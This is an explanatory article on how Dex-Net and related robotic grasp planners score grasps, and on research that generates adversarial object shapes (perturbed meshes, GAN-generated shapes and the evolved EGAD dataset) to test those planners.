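# Adversarial object shapes against Dex-Net and other robotic grasp planners

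## How does Dex-Net judge whether a grasp will hold?

A grasp planner is software that works out where a robot's fingers should close on an object. From a 3D model or a camera image, it generates candidate grasps, scores each one and picks the one with the highest score. Dex-Net, short for Dexterity Network, is a series of grasp planners and their datasets that Jeff Mahler and Ken Goldberg began at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the project's page, Berkeley AUTOLAB's *Dex-Net*, the goal is to reliably grasp a wide variety of rigid objects, from household items to industrial parts. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 plan for a parallel-jaw gripper, a robot hand with two opposed fingers that close along one line. Version 3.0 added suction cups, and version 4.0 chooses between the gripper and suction.

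Researchers have since looked for object shapes on which Dex-Net and similar planners do badly, usually called adversarial objects. They have evolved such shapes, generated them with neural networks and made them by deforming existing 3D models, and they have 3D-printed some of them for real robots to pick up. A robot can drop an adversarial object for two different reasons. Two fingers may hardly be able to hold the object at all, in which case no planner could have done much better, or the planner may have given a high score to a grasp that was never going to work. Telling these apart takes some mechanics, to understand what the score measures and how Dex-Net arrives at it.

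### Friction and the antipodal condition

A finger can push on an object but cannot pull it. Without friction it could push only straight in, along the surface normal (the direction at right angles to the surface). Friction allows some sideways force as well, and Coulomb's law sets the limit. The sideways part of the force, f_t, can be at most μ times the perpendicular part, f_n, where μ is the coefficient of friction:

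f_t ≤ μ f_n

The push can therefore lean away from the normal by up to arctan(μ). The pushes within this limit fill the friction cone, a cone around the normal whose half-angle is arctan(μ). This half-angle is 26.6 degrees for μ = 0.5 and is larger for a grippier fingertip.

When a second finger pushes on the other side, the object stays still only if the two pushes cancel. They must be equal and opposite and act along the same line, since opposite pushes along parallel lines would twist the object. That line has to pass through both contacts, so each finger must be able to push along it without slipping. This means the line must lie inside both friction cones. A grasp that meets this condition is called antipodal.

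On a box with parallel sides, the line follows both normals, so the full 26.6 degrees of margin remain. On a wedge whose sides each lean by 20 degrees, the margin is 6.6 degrees. At 30 degrees the wedge slips out, and squeezing harder does not help, because the force pushing it out grows in proportion to the friction.

The more tightly a surface curves, the more accurately the fingers must be placed. Suppose two fingertips close on a ball of radius r, but a distance d off centre. The normals at the contacts then tilt away from the closing line by arcsin(d/r), so at μ = 0.5 the fingers can miss the centre by about 45% of the radius and still hold. That allows an error of 9 mm on a ball with a radius of 20 mm, but only 2.2 mm on a knob with a radius of 5 mm. Robots do miss by that much. *Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017) used a baseline system that matched camera data to stored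 3D models and located known objects with a median error of 4.5 mm.

### The Ferrari-Canny score

The antipodal condition is a yes-or-no test. A planner that has to choose among hundreds of antipodal grasps needs a number.

The starting point is the wrench. A force F that acts at a point p on an object also produces a torque τ = p × F about the object's centre of mass. Write the force and the torque together as one six-number vector and the result is a wrench. Forces and torques come in different units, so one first divides the torque by some length ρ:

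w = (F, τ/ρ)

The choice of ρ is partly subjective. In *Grasp quality measures*, Roa and Suárez (2014) mention options such as the object's radius of gyration and the largest distance from its centre of mass to its surface.

*Planning Optimal Grasps* (Ferrari and Canny, 1992) uses wrenches to score grasps. It replaces each friction cone with a pyramid and considers a push along each of the pyramid's edges, with a force of one unit perpendicular to the object's surface. Each push produces a wrench, which is a point in six-dimensional space. The convex hull of these points (the smallest region without dents that contains them all) holds every wrench the fingers can exert while their perpendicular forces add up to at most one unit. If the origin lies inside the hull, the fingers can counter a disturbance from any direction. This property is called force closure, which *The Synthesis of Force-Closure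 Grasps in the Plane* (Nguyen, 1985) defines as the ability to exert arbitrary force and moment on the object through the contacts.

The Ferrari-Canny score, usually written ε, is the distance from the origin to the nearest point on the hull's boundary:

ε = min ‖w‖, over all w on the boundary of the hull

ε is the largest disturbance that the grasp can withstand in its weakest direction, per unit of squeezing force. When ε = 0, the grasp cannot resist even a small disturbance in at least one direction.

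In a flat example small enough to work out by hand, two fingers grip a square at the middle of its left and right sides. Each side is one unit from the centre, and μ = 0.5. A wrench in the plane has three numbers: horizontal force, vertical force and torque. Each friction cone has two edges, so there are four wrenches: (1, 0.5, −0.5), (1, −0.5, 0.5), (−1, 0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5, −0.5). These are the corners of a tetrahedron whose four faces each lie exactly 1/3 from the origin, so ε = 1/3. The fingers could resist a pure shove of 0.5 along the gripped sides, but the score is lower because the worst disturbances combine a shove with a twist. With μ = 0.4 the score drops to 0.27, and with no friction it drops to zero.

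In three dimensions, two fingers that touch an object at mathematical points cannot stop it from spinning about the line that joins them, so the hull is flat in that direction and every two-finger grasp scores zero. Real fingertips are soft and touch over a small area, which gives them some resistance to spin. According to *REACH*, a later study by Danielczuk, Xu and colleagues in the same Berkeley group, the Dex-Net training data use a "soft point contact" model, in which each contact can exert a limited torque about its normal in addition to the friction force.

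The score has well-known weaknesses. It depends on the point about which torques are computed and on the choice of ρ. *Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping*, a 2016 primer, adds that the score is too conservative because it judges a grasp against every conceivable disturbance, when far fewer are realistic. The Berkeley group later moved to a narrower test, and Danielczuk and colleagues count a grasp as successful if it resists gravity. ε is still the reference point for work on analytic grasp metrics, and *FIRMGrasp* (2026) begins its account of the field with it.

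### Averaging over what can go wrong

The score described so far is calculated as if the fingers land exactly as planned, the object's position is known exactly, and the friction has been measured. None of these conditions holds on a working robot, so a grasp on the tip of a small knob can have an excellent calculated ε and still fail after a 3 mm slip.

Dex-Net's answer is to average. For a given grasp, the program draws a random error in the object's pose, a random error in the gripper's pose and a random friction coefficient, works out where the fingers now touch, and computes ε again. It does this many times and takes the mean:

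E_Q = (1/N) Σ ε(grasp, with the i-th random draw of pose errors and friction)

This mean is called the robust grasp quality because a grasp scores well only if similar grasps also score well. A decent grasp whose neighbours are also decent scores higher than an excellent grasp whose neighbours are poor.

Variation in friction alone can lower a grasp's average score. For Dex-Net 2.0, Mahler and colleagues model the friction coefficient μ as a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. A wedge whose sides lean by 25 degrees passes the antipodal test at the mean value but slips whenever μ falls below tan(25°), or 0.466, which happens in about 37% of draws. Each of those draws counts as zero in the average. A box with parallel sides scores slightly lower when friction is low, but its score never drops to zero.

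A grasp can score well on average despite a number of drops, because a few very firm outcomes can make up for them. To guard against this, *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) computes the Ferrari-Canny margin at a pessimistic friction value, the mean of the lowest part of the friction distribution.

The sampling is also slow, because each grasp needs many evaluations of ε and a robot that faces a new object has to compare hundreds of grasps. In *Large-scale supervised learning of the grasp robustness of surface patch pairs*, Seita, Pokorny and Mahler (2016) ran the sampling in advance on 1.66 million grasps and trained random forests and neural networks to predict the result from the shape of the surface around the two contacts. Dex-Net 2.0 makes a similar prediction from a camera image.

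### From a known mesh to a depth image

In *Dex-Net 1.0*, Mahler, Pokorny and colleagues (2016) assembled a dataset of more than 10,000 3D models and 2.5 million parallel-jaw grasps. It gives each grasp an estimated probability of force closure, which is the share of random draws in which ε stays above zero. This is a cruder measure than the average of ε because it counts a grasp that barely holds the same as a firm one. For Dex-Net 2.0, the group used the same sampling to estimate the average.

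Either way, the calculation starts from a complete 3D mesh, so a robot using it must first recognise the object and work out how it is lying. But the result is easy to interpret, because a low score follows from the shape, the gripper and the errors that the programmer assumed, with no trained network involved in the physics.

Dex-Net 2.0, from 2017, works from a depth image, whose pixels give distance from the camera instead of colour, so it no longer needs a mesh at the moment of grasping. Its main component, the Grasp Quality Convolutional Neural Network (GQ-CNN), takes this image and a candidate grasp and estimates the chance that the grasp will succeed.

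Mahler and colleagues produced the training data entirely by computer. They took 1,500 meshes, 1,371 of them synthetic and 129 from laser scans, and scaled each to fit a gripper that opens 5 cm. On every mesh they sampled up to 100 antipodal grasps and computed the robust grasp quality of each. Then they cut the score down to a yes or a no. A grasp gets the label 1 if its robust quality exceeds 0.002 and the gripper hits neither the object nor the table on the way in, and the label 0 otherwise. (The 0.002 depends on how Dex-Net scales torque, so it does not compare with the 1/3 of the flat example.)

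The program then placed each object on a virtual table in the poses in which it could rest and rendered depth images from a virtual camera 65 to 75 cm away. For every grasp, it cropped the image to 32 × 32 pixels, centred on the grasp and rotated so that the closing line of the fingers lay along the middle row. The network therefore never has to learn that a rotated grasp is still the same grasp. During training, the program also added random noise to imitate a real depth camera. The dataset contained 6.7 million labelled examples, of which about 21.2% were labelled 1. With 1,500 meshes and at most 100 grasps each, the full set covers at most 150,000 distinct grasps, so the average grasp appears in dozens of images.

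The GQ-CNN has two inputs, the small image and the gripper's distance from the camera. Four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with about 18 million parameters in total, turn them into a number between 0 and 1. If S is the label, u the grasp and y the image, training pushes this number towards

Q(u, y) = E[S | u, y]

which is the probability that a grasp that looks like this one has the label 1. The number does not measure how firm the grip is, since the threshold threw that information away. An output of 0.95 means that the grasp very probably clears the bar, perhaps by a hair.

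The standard GQ-CNN learned to predict the analytic score, not the results of real grasps, so even a perfect imitation would repeat any errors in the physics behind that score. On 1.3 million held-out examples, the network agreed with the label 85.7% of the time, while a program that always answered "no" would agree about 79% of the time. The researchers split the data by image and not by object, so the held-out images showed the same 1,500 meshes as the training images. The GQ-CNN can still be a good planner, because a planner needs only one good grasp per object, but there is plenty of room for error on a shape unlike any of the 1,500.

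To plan a grasp, the program first finds the places in the depth image where distance changes sharply, which are mostly the object's edges. It draws random pairs of edge pixels and keeps those that pass the antipodal test, at first with μ = 0.4. If too few pairs pass, it raises μ and tries again, until it has around 1,000 candidate grasps at various heights above the table. The GQ-CNN scores them all, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one that the arm can reach without hitting the table. Planning took about 0.8 seconds on a 2017 desktop computer.

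Because the planner picks the grasp with the highest score, if the network overrates a handful of grasps among a thousand, the planner is likely to pick one of them. Underrating a good grasp usually does no harm, because another good one takes its place. Mahler and colleagues also found that the GQ-CNN gave nonzero scores to grasps that missed the object altogether, which they attributed to the lack of such grasps in the training data.

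Dex-Net 2.0 always reaches down from above, while current planners choose a full position and orientation (six degrees of freedom, or 6-DOF). *GraspGen-X* (Han, Chao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to propose grasps and a second network to rank them, with more than 2 billion simulated grasps as training data. Robots led by a vision-language model often call such a planner as a tool. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) also describes planners that take spoken or written instructions into account and large pretrained grasp models that researchers fine-tune.

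### Two meanings of "adversarial shape"

In the Dex-Net papers, "adversarial" describes an object's geometry. The 2017 study used eight 3D-printed objects with "adversarial" features, such as smooth curved surfaces and narrow openings, chosen because they are awkward to hold. In the rest of machine learning, the word describes an input designed to make a trained model get it wrong. *AdvGrasp* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for targeting only a network's predictions, and instead deforms objects so that they are physically harder to lift and hold steady.

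The first meaning is a hard-to-grasp shape, one that offers a specified gripper few or no reliable grasps, whichever planner is used. A planner that gives every grasp on such a shape a low score is correct. The second meaning is a shape that produces false positives, which are grasps that the planner rates as likely to succeed but that fail when the robot tries them. The planner is wrong about these grasps, though the shape may have good ones elsewhere.

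Ordinary objects produce both kinds of drop. In *Dex-Net 2.0*, the robot held on to the object in 94 of 100 trials with 40 household objects. The network had predicted a better than even chance of success for 69 of the chosen grasps, and 68 of those held. By subtraction, 26 of the other 31 also held. So one of the six drops was a false positive, and in the other five the robot attempted a grasp that the network had given no better than an even chance.

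| | The grasp holds | The grasp fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner predicts success** | Correct prediction (68 trials) | False positive: the planner is wrong (1 trial) |
| **Planner predicts failure** | False negative: the planner is too pessimistic (26 trials) | Correct prediction; if every other grasp fails too, the shape is hard to grasp (5 trials) |

The table classifies single grasps, and judging a shape takes many of them. A search that changes a shape until the planner's best score is low will end up in the bottom row, so it can never produce a false positive. To find false positives, which belong in the top right, a search needs a separate test of whether the grasp holds, from a physics calculation or a real robot, and it has to look for shapes on which that test and the planner's score disagree.

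## How were simple shapes altered so that two fingers lose their grip?

The group behind Dex-Net also looked for shapes that defeat it. In *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019), including Mahler and Goldberg, changed simple shapes such as crossed cylinders and bottles while keeping their general look, and measured how much harder they became to hold with a parallel-jaw gripper. In an article for the computer company Dell, Graham quotes Mahler as saying the aim was to "probe for failure modes that provide deeper insight into a method".

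The idea came from computer vision, where tiny changes to a picture can mislead a trained network. Wang and colleagues define adversarial grasp objects as physically similar to a given object but significantly less graspable under a specified grasping policy, the rule by which a robot chooses its grasp. An altered bottle therefore qualifies if it is much harder to hold than the original, even if it is still fairly easy to hold and the planner judges it correctly.

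### One number for a whole object

Dex-Net scores grasps, but a search over shapes needs a score for objects. Wang and colleagues sample many grasps on an object, rate each one with the reliability measure of Dex-Net 1.0, and take the 75th percentile, which is the value that a quarter of the grasps reach or exceed. The result is the object's graspability:

G(object) = 75th percentile of q(u₁), q(u₂), …, q(u_N)

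Here q(u) is the quality of grasp u, calculated with random errors in position and friction. A lower G means the object is harder to grasp. Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2020) adopted the same percentile in *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset for diversity and reproducibility*, sampling 100 antipodal grasps per object and computing the robust Ferrari-Canny quality of each.

The scoring uses no camera or neural network. Berkeley AUTOLAB describes Dex-Net 1.0 as designed for analysing grasps in the cloud across large collections of meshes. A search that rates many candidate shapes requires that kind of bulk calculation.

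A percentile is a sensible target for such a search, because the best of 100 random grasps depends a lot on luck and the mean depends heavily on poor grasps that no planner would choose. But the sampler keeps only antipodal grasps, so having very few of them does not lower a shape's score, as long as the program can find enough to fill its sample. The percentile also counts grasps on all sides of the object equally, although a robot that reaches down to a table cannot use many of them.

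*Improving Robotic Grasping Ability Through Deep Shape Generation* (2022) instead summarizes grasp quality by the share of sampled antipodal grasps whose robust quality exceeds 0.002, the threshold Dex-Net 2.0 uses for its labels. This share is easier to interpret because it measures how many of the grasps are good enough. Unlike the percentile, however, it does not change when grasp qualities shift without crossing the threshold.

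### Tilting faces by moving vertices

A mesh represents a surface as flat triangles that share corners, called vertices. Moving one vertex tilts every triangle that meets there, and smaller triangles tilt more. If one side of a triangle stays fixed and the opposite corner moves out by 1 mm, the triangle tilts by about 11 degrees when the corner is 5 mm from that side, but only about 2 degrees when it is 30 mm away.

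Two of the three algorithms search for antipodal faces, which are pairs of faces that two fingers could squeeze, and move the vertices of those faces so that the faces oppose each other less directly. Moving other vertices would change the object's appearance but have little effect on its best grasps.

The first algorithm moves a shape's vertices at random. Ackerman describes its use on a cuboctahedron, a solid with eight triangular and six square faces, in *Adversarial Objects Train Robots To Improve Ability To Grasp*, an article reposted from IEEE Spectrum. Each of the 14 faces on a regular cuboctahedron is parallel to one on the far side, which gives a gripper seven pairs of surfaces to pinch. The researchers shifted the vertices in simulation until no two surfaces were directly opposed.

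The second algorithm moves the vertices by a fixed procedure rather than at random, but it has the same aim of turning one surface of an opposing pair away from the other. The clearest examples of such regular changes among the group's printed objects are altered cubes. One has a shallow pyramid on each of three faces, and Graham describes another with part of one surface shaved to make a new, slippery plane.

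Both algorithms need a limit on how far the shape may change. Otherwise, a search for low graspability could turn any object into a cone, which two fingers can hardly pinch, or make it wider than the gripper can open. Wang and colleagues therefore constrain the geometry to keep the altered object similar to the original. Even so, the jaws may fit only around the narrower parts of some printed objects. According to Graham, these objects measure around 10 cm and the robot has 5 cm grippers.

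### Generating new shapes with a neural network

The third algorithm generates whole shapes with a neural network, so it needs a way to write any shape as a fixed number of values. Meshes are awkward for this because two bottles rarely have the same number of vertices. Wang and colleagues use discrete signed distance functions instead. A program lays a regular 3D grid over the space around the object and stores, at each grid point, the distance to the nearest surface, with a minus sign if the point is inside. For a ball of radius r centred on the origin, the value at a point x is

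f(x) = ‖x‖ − r

The surface is wherever f = 0. Every shape becomes a same-sized block of numbers, which a convolutional network can process much as it would an image. Marking each grid cell as full or empty would be simpler, but it would turn a curved surface into a staircase whose steps all face along the grid's axes. That would ruin the friction calculation, which depends on the direction the surface faces at each contact.

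The shapes come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into shapes, and the discriminator learns to tell those shapes from the ones in a training set. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing shapes, until its output resembles the training set. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to grasping.

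On its own, a GAN trained on bottles produces ordinary bottles. To steer it towards awkward ones, Wang and colleagues combine it with a variation of the cross-entropy method, a general technique for searching when only scores are available and no one can easily calculate which small change would improve them. The combined search repeats four steps:

1. Generate a batch of shapes.
2. Calculate the graspability of each.
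3. Keep the shapes with the lowest graspability.
4. Train the generator on those shapes, and start again.

The standard cross-entropy method fits a simple probability distribution, such as a bell curve, to the samples kept from each round and draws the next batch from it. Here the GAN replaces that distribution, because no simple formula describes the range of possible bottles.

The first round only selects existing shapes in the class that are already hard to hold, which alone can lower average graspability quite a bit. If graspability within a class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, the lowest fifth of the shapes average 14% below the mean. Later rounds can lower it further because the generator can produce shapes that were not in the original set.

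### How far graspability fell

Wang and colleagues tried all three algorithms on intersected cylinders, intersected prisms and bottles from ShapeNet, a large public collection of 3D models. The table gives the reduction in graspability.

| | Random perturbation | Systematic perturbation | GAN with cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intersected cylinders** | 32% | 32% | 22% |
| **Intersected prisms** | 12% | 11% | 36% |
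| **ShapeNet bottles** | 32% | 21% | 17% |

All nine figures are reductions in a calculated score, so they describe grasping as Dex-Net models it. Wang and colleagues also 3D-printed some of the objects, and report that simulation and physical experiments confirmed that all three algorithms reduce graspability.

Random changes did at least as well as systematic ones on every class, and clearly better on the bottles. The prisms stand out because moving vertices lowered their graspability by only about a tenth, while the GAN lowered it by more than a third. Triangle size may be part of the reason. Approximating a curved surface takes many narrow triangles, which tilt sharply when a vertex moves slightly, while the flat side of a prism can consist of a few large ones that barely tilt. Under a tight limit on changes to the shape, the vertex methods would then have little effect on prisms. The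 GAN avoids this problem because it does not edit existing triangles.

If that explanation is right, it also casts some doubt on the high figures for cylinders and bottles. The physics calculation places each finger on a single triangle and uses the direction that triangle faces. Tilting many small triangles at random makes the surface slightly rough, which lowers the calculated score. But a real fingertip covers several small triangles at once and averages out some of the roughness, so the printed bottle may be easier to hold than its mesh's score implies.

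The GAN column is not quite comparable with the other two, because a vertex method has to stay close to the one bottle it starts from, while the GAN learns what bottles look like in general and can produce any shape that resembles a bottle. The GAN also benefits from the selection effect described above. Its 36% on prisms therefore doesn't show that it would beat the vertex methods if every new prism had to stay equally close to a particular original.

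A fall of a third also may not make an object hard to hold. Morrison and colleagues used the same percentile to rank shapes by difficulty, from 0.004 for the easiest to 0.0005 for the hardest, an eightfold range. On that scale, a 32% fall could take an object from 0.003 to 0.00204. A quarter of its sampled grasps would still exceed the 0.002 threshold, leaving plenty of options for a planner that needs only one good grasp.

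*AdvGrasp* describes the aim of Wang and colleagues as objects that are hard to grasp from any angle, and argues that this makes the optimisation much more complex and often produces unrealistic, conspicuous deformations. *AdvGrasp* instead attacks particular grasps. The criticism has some merit, since a score for the whole object does require changes all over it. But "from any angle" overstates what a 75th percentile measures, because up to a quarter of the grasps can stay as good as they were. At least one of the objects, the cube with pyramids, also looks very much like the original.

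### The cube with shallow pyramids

Ackerman describes an altered cube with shallow pyramids on three of its six sides and a flat face opposite each pyramid. The smallest pyramid has a slope of 10 degrees. When two fingers pinch the cube, one of them presses on an angled surface. According to Ackerman, the force tends to twist the cube, which often makes the grasp fail.

Coulomb's law makes this surprising. Suppose the jaws close square to the flat face. On that side, the finger pushes straight along the surface normal and needs no friction. On the other side, the finger pushes at 10 degrees to the normal of the pyramid's side, so it holds if

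10° ≤ arctan(μ), or μ ≥ tan(10°) ≈ 0.18

If the gripper turns 5 degrees, the line between the contacts leans equally away from both normals, and each finger needs a friction coefficient of only tan(5°), or about 0.09. In general, two surfaces that are θ away from parallel allow a square grip if θ ≤ arctan(μ) and a tilted grip if θ ≤ 2 arctan(μ). At μ = 0.5, the limits on θ are 26.6 and 53.1 degrees.

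So a shape can lack exactly opposite faces and still offer a gripper good grasps. With ordinary friction, a gripper can hold a 10-degree pyramid by its sides. Robitzki, in *Engineers Build "Adversarial Objects" to Confuse Grabby Robots*, writes that the angled faces leave the robot grabbing at corners and points. That would be accurate if there were no friction, because the two surfaces would then have to be exactly parallel.

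The next table extends the calculation to steeper pyramids. The "slips" columns give the share of friction values, drawn at random from the Dex-Net 2.0 distribution (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1), for which the grasp slips. The ε columns give the Ferrari-Canny score at μ = 0.5 for the earlier flat example, a square with fingers at the middle of its left and right sides. Here those sides are out of parallel by the stated angle.

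| Slope | Square grip: μ needed | Slips | ε | Tilted grip: μ needed | Slips | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| 10° | 0.18 | 0.06% | 0.21 | 0.09 | under 0.01% | 0.27 |
| 20° | 0.36 | 9% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.06% | 0.21 |
| 30° | 0.58 | 78% | 0 | 0.27 | 1% | 0.15 |

With a square grip, a slope of 10 degrees cuts ε by 36%. That is as large as the biggest reduction in graspability that Wang and colleagues report, but the chance of slipping is still well under one in a thousand. The slope reduces the grasp's margin against disturbances, but this matters little if the friction, contact and aim are roughly as the model assumes.

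### Why would such a cube slip?

The real cubes did slip, so the real grasps must have been worse in some way than this calculation assumes. Low friction is the obvious possible cause. If μ is 0.2, the friction cone has a half-angle of 11.3 degrees. A square grip on the 10-degree slope then has a margin of only 1.3 degrees, so a gripper misaligned by 2 degrees in the wrong direction drops the cube. On a plain cube, the same gripper could be misaligned by 11 degrees and still hold.

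This fits an extra caption preserved in Tech in Japan's *Special objects that are difficult to grab robots*, a translated copy of Ackerman's article. According to the caption, a gripper with point contacts picks up a regular cube but fails on the adversarial one. A low coefficient of friction would explain the difference, and hard fingertips on smooth printed plastic could plausibly have one. The researchers seem to have had a slippery contact in mind, since they wore thimbles to imitate a robot's steel fingers when they pinched the objects by hand.

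Misalignment alone explains much less. At μ = 0.5, a square grip on the 10-degree slope tolerates a further 16.6 degrees of error, which would be very poor aim for a robot. The fingertips could also be offset from each other. On a cube 50 mm wide, a 3 mm offset tilts the line between the contacts by 3.4 degrees and raises the friction coefficient needed from 0.18 to at most 0.24. Errors of this size are serious only if the fingertips are slippery rather than rubber-like.

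Steeper faces are another possible explanation. The shallowest pyramid has a slope of 10 degrees, and the other two may well be steeper. A robot can't always choose the easiest pair of faces to grip. When the cube rests on the flat face opposite the shallowest pyramid, that pyramid points upwards, and a gripper coming from above can only pinch the other two pairs. If their slope is 30 degrees, a square grip fails at the average friction of 0.5. But a planner with the exact mesh should predict this and turn the gripper, and the tilted grip would slip in only about 1% of cases. Steep faces could therefore explain frequent drops of highly rated grasps only in combination with low friction or poor aim.

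The pyramids should be much more of a problem for pointed fingers than for wide, flat finger pads. A pointed finger that lands on the side of a pyramid has to push against a slope. A wide pad would meet the tip first, and if it stays parallel to the flat face on the other side, it can press the tip straight towards that face without needing friction to counter the slope.

Point contacts also do little to resist spin, so if a robot grips a cube to one side of its centre of mass, gravity can swing the cube around the line between the two contacts. The plain cube has this weakness too, so it cannot fully explain why fingers lose their grip on the altered shapes, but it leaves less room for other errors. A finger that starts to slide down a slope also moves out of line with the opposite finger's push, and the two forces then twist the object, much as Ackerman describes.

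Low friction combined with small aiming errors seems the simplest of these explanations, because it doesn't require steeper faces and it predicts that the plain cube will hold. But Ackerman's article doesn't give the friction coefficient or the slopes of the larger pyramids, so steep faces could have contributed just as much.

### Predicted 100%, achieved 13%

The drops come from real-world testing that Ackerman calls preliminary. In simulation, a Dex-Net policy computed a grasp for each object and predicted that it would succeed 100% of the time. A parallel-jaw gripper with point-contact fingers then tried to pick up the printed objects, and it succeeded in 13% of attempts on the adversarial cubes and cuboctahedra.

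Most of these grasps were therefore false positives, even allowing for a small sample. The article doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were only 15, with two successes, the true success rate could be as high as about 40%, still far below 100%. A comparison rate for ordinary cubes would be more useful than further attempts on the altered ones. The captioned picture shows that the gripper can lift a plain cube, but if it managed this only half the time, the pyramids would explain only part of the failure rate. The 13% also covers only the cubes and cuboctahedra, not the cylinders from the GAN.

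There are two reasons why Dex-Net can predict 100% for these objects even though the search that produced them lowers Dex-Net's own measure of graspability.

Graspability is a percentile over many grasps, but the robot carries out only the best one. For example, an object might have 100 sampled grasps, 40 firm ones with a quality of 0.004 and 60 weak ones with a quality of 0.001. One search could ruin half of the firm grasps and leave the rest alone, so the best grasp would still have a quality of 0.004. Another could weaken every grasp by 32%, which would lower the best to about 0.0027.

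| | 75th percentile | Share above 0.002 | Best grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original object** | 0.004 | 40% | 0.004 |
| **Half of the firm grasps ruined** | 0.001 | 20% | 0.004 |
| **Every grasp weakened by 32%** | 0.0027 | 40% | 0.0027 |

In the first case, graspability falls by 75%, but the robot's grasp is exactly as good as before. In the second, the best grasp gets worse but stays above the threshold for success. To make sure that the planner has no good grasp left, a search would have to lower the score of the best one. This is harder because each time the search worsens the best grasp, the second best replaces it, so the search has to worsen nearly all of them.

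The other reason is that Dex-Net 1.0 estimates the probability of force closure, which doesn't measure how firm a grasp is. On the 10-degree slope, friction is high enough in more than 99.9% of draws. When friction is around 0.5 and the fingers land in roughly the right place, the physics alone gives a prediction that rounds to 100%, without any error by a neural network. The slope clearly affects a measure based on ε but hardly affects one based on the probability of force closure.

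The search never compared predictions with real outcomes, so it could not have optimized for this gap. It tilted surfaces to lower a score, which also used up the margin that protects a grasp against conditions the model does not include. A plain cube has so much margin that a planner can assume a friction coefficient of 0.5 when the real value is 0.2 and still correctly predict that the grasp will hold. On the altered cube, a grasp that is nearly certain to succeed at 0.5 will probably fail at 0.2.

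## What does evolution find when it searches for shapes that are hard to grasp?

Wang and colleagues started from particular objects and made them harder to grasp. A year later, Morrison and colleagues used the same percentile score to build a collection of test objects spread evenly from easy to hard and from simple to intricate. Most research teams tested their planners on household objects they had chosen themselves, which made results hard to compare. The large mesh collections had been made for object recognition and covered only a few kinds of objects. Morrison and colleagues therefore used artificial evolution to generate new shapes, producing the 2,331 objects in the Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset (EGAD).

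### A shape as a small network

An evolutionary algorithm makes altered copies of existing candidates and keeps some of them, so the description of each candidate must still produce something usable after random changes. EGAD describes each shape with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a position in space and outputs one number. The shape is solid wherever that number exceeds a threshold.

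The network's inputs are the coordinates x, y and z, each between −1 and 1, and the distances from the centre and from each of the three axes. Each node applies a sine, a sigmoid, a Gaussian or no function at all. If the output is e^(−r²), where r is the distance from the centre, and the threshold is 0.5, the shape is a ball of radius 0.83. If r is instead the distance from the z axis, the shape is a cylinder. Adding 0.1 × sin(10z) to the output makes the cylinder's radius vary between 0.71 and 0.96 along its length, which gives it about three ribs.

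Changing one connection in a CPPN can add ribs to a whole object, which would take hundreds of coordinated changes if each vertex were moved separately. CPPNs also produce symmetry and repetition easily, as biological development does. For this reason, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) used them to evolve the bodies of simulated walking creatures in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*.

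To get a mesh, the program evaluates the network on a 25 × 25 × 25 grid and wraps triangles around the filled region with a standard method called marching cubes. It then smooths the surface, keeps only the largest piece, and removes features too small to print. The networks evolve by NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which adds and removes nodes and connections and changes their weights and functions. NEAT can also combine parts of two parent networks.

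### Measuring complexity

Morrison and colleagues took their complexity measure from Auerbach and Bongard. It starts with the angular deficit at each vertex j of the mesh, which is the amount by which the angles φ of the triangles that meet there fall short of a full turn:

Φ_j = 2π − Σ φ_i

On a flat surface the deficit is zero. It is positive at a peak and negative at a saddle. The program sorts the deficits of all vertices into 512 equal bins between −2π and 2π, and computes the entropy of the result, where p_b is the share of vertices in bin b:

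H = −Σ p_b log p_b

On a plain cube with eight vertices, three right angles meet at every corner. Each deficit is 2π − 3π/2 = π/2, so all eight vertices fall in the same bin, giving p = 1 and H = −1 × log 1 = 0. A shape needs many different amounts of curvature to score highly. According to Auerbach and Bongard, these scores correlate strongly with people's judgements of complexity. Among the 9,800 best creatures from their runs, the five simplest scored 0.66 to 0.88 and the five most complex scored 3.74 to 3.84.

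One weakness of the measure is that it counts vertices, not area. Halving every edge of the cube and dividing the faces to match gives a mesh with 26 vertices, 18 of which have a deficit of zero. The entropy rises to 0.62 (with natural logarithms), although the cube's shape is unchanged. With 20 divisions per edge, it falls to 0.02. This matters little when comparing EGAD's own objects, because one procedure makes all their meshes, but it makes comparisons with meshes from other sources less reliable.

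### An archive in place of a winner

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm breeds from the fittest candidates and tends to end up with many versions of one design. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), Mouret and Clune proposed MAP-Elites, which divides the space of possible designs into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. When they evolved soft robots, MAP-Elites covered far more of the space than two conventional methods given the same number of evaluations, but its best robot was not significantly better than the best robots those methods found.

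EGAD's archive has 25 × 25 cells. One axis is complexity, from 1 to 5, and the other is graspability, from 0.004 at the easy end to 0.0005 at the hard end. A cell holds up to four objects. After filling the archive with random networks, the program repeats five steps:

1. Draw 100 networks from the archive at random, then mutate and cross them.
2. Turn each new network into a mesh and scale it to the gripper.
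3. Compute its complexity, and its graspability from 100 sampled grasps.
4. Put it in the cell that matches the two values.
5. If a cell now holds more than four objects, discard the least diverse until four remain.

After 2,000 rounds, the program has tried 200,000 shapes and scored up to 20 million grasps, averaging each score over random errors. The code page for *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset* therefore recommends a machine with many cores.

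Step 5 needs a measure of diversity. The program reduces each mesh to a Reeb graph, a kind of skeleton that records how the parts of the surface connect, and compares the graphs of two objects to get a similarity between 0 and 1. The distance between the objects is 1 minus that similarity. An object's diversity is its average distance to the 10 most similar objects anywhere in the archive:

ρ(m) = (1/10) Σ (1 − sim(m, m_i))

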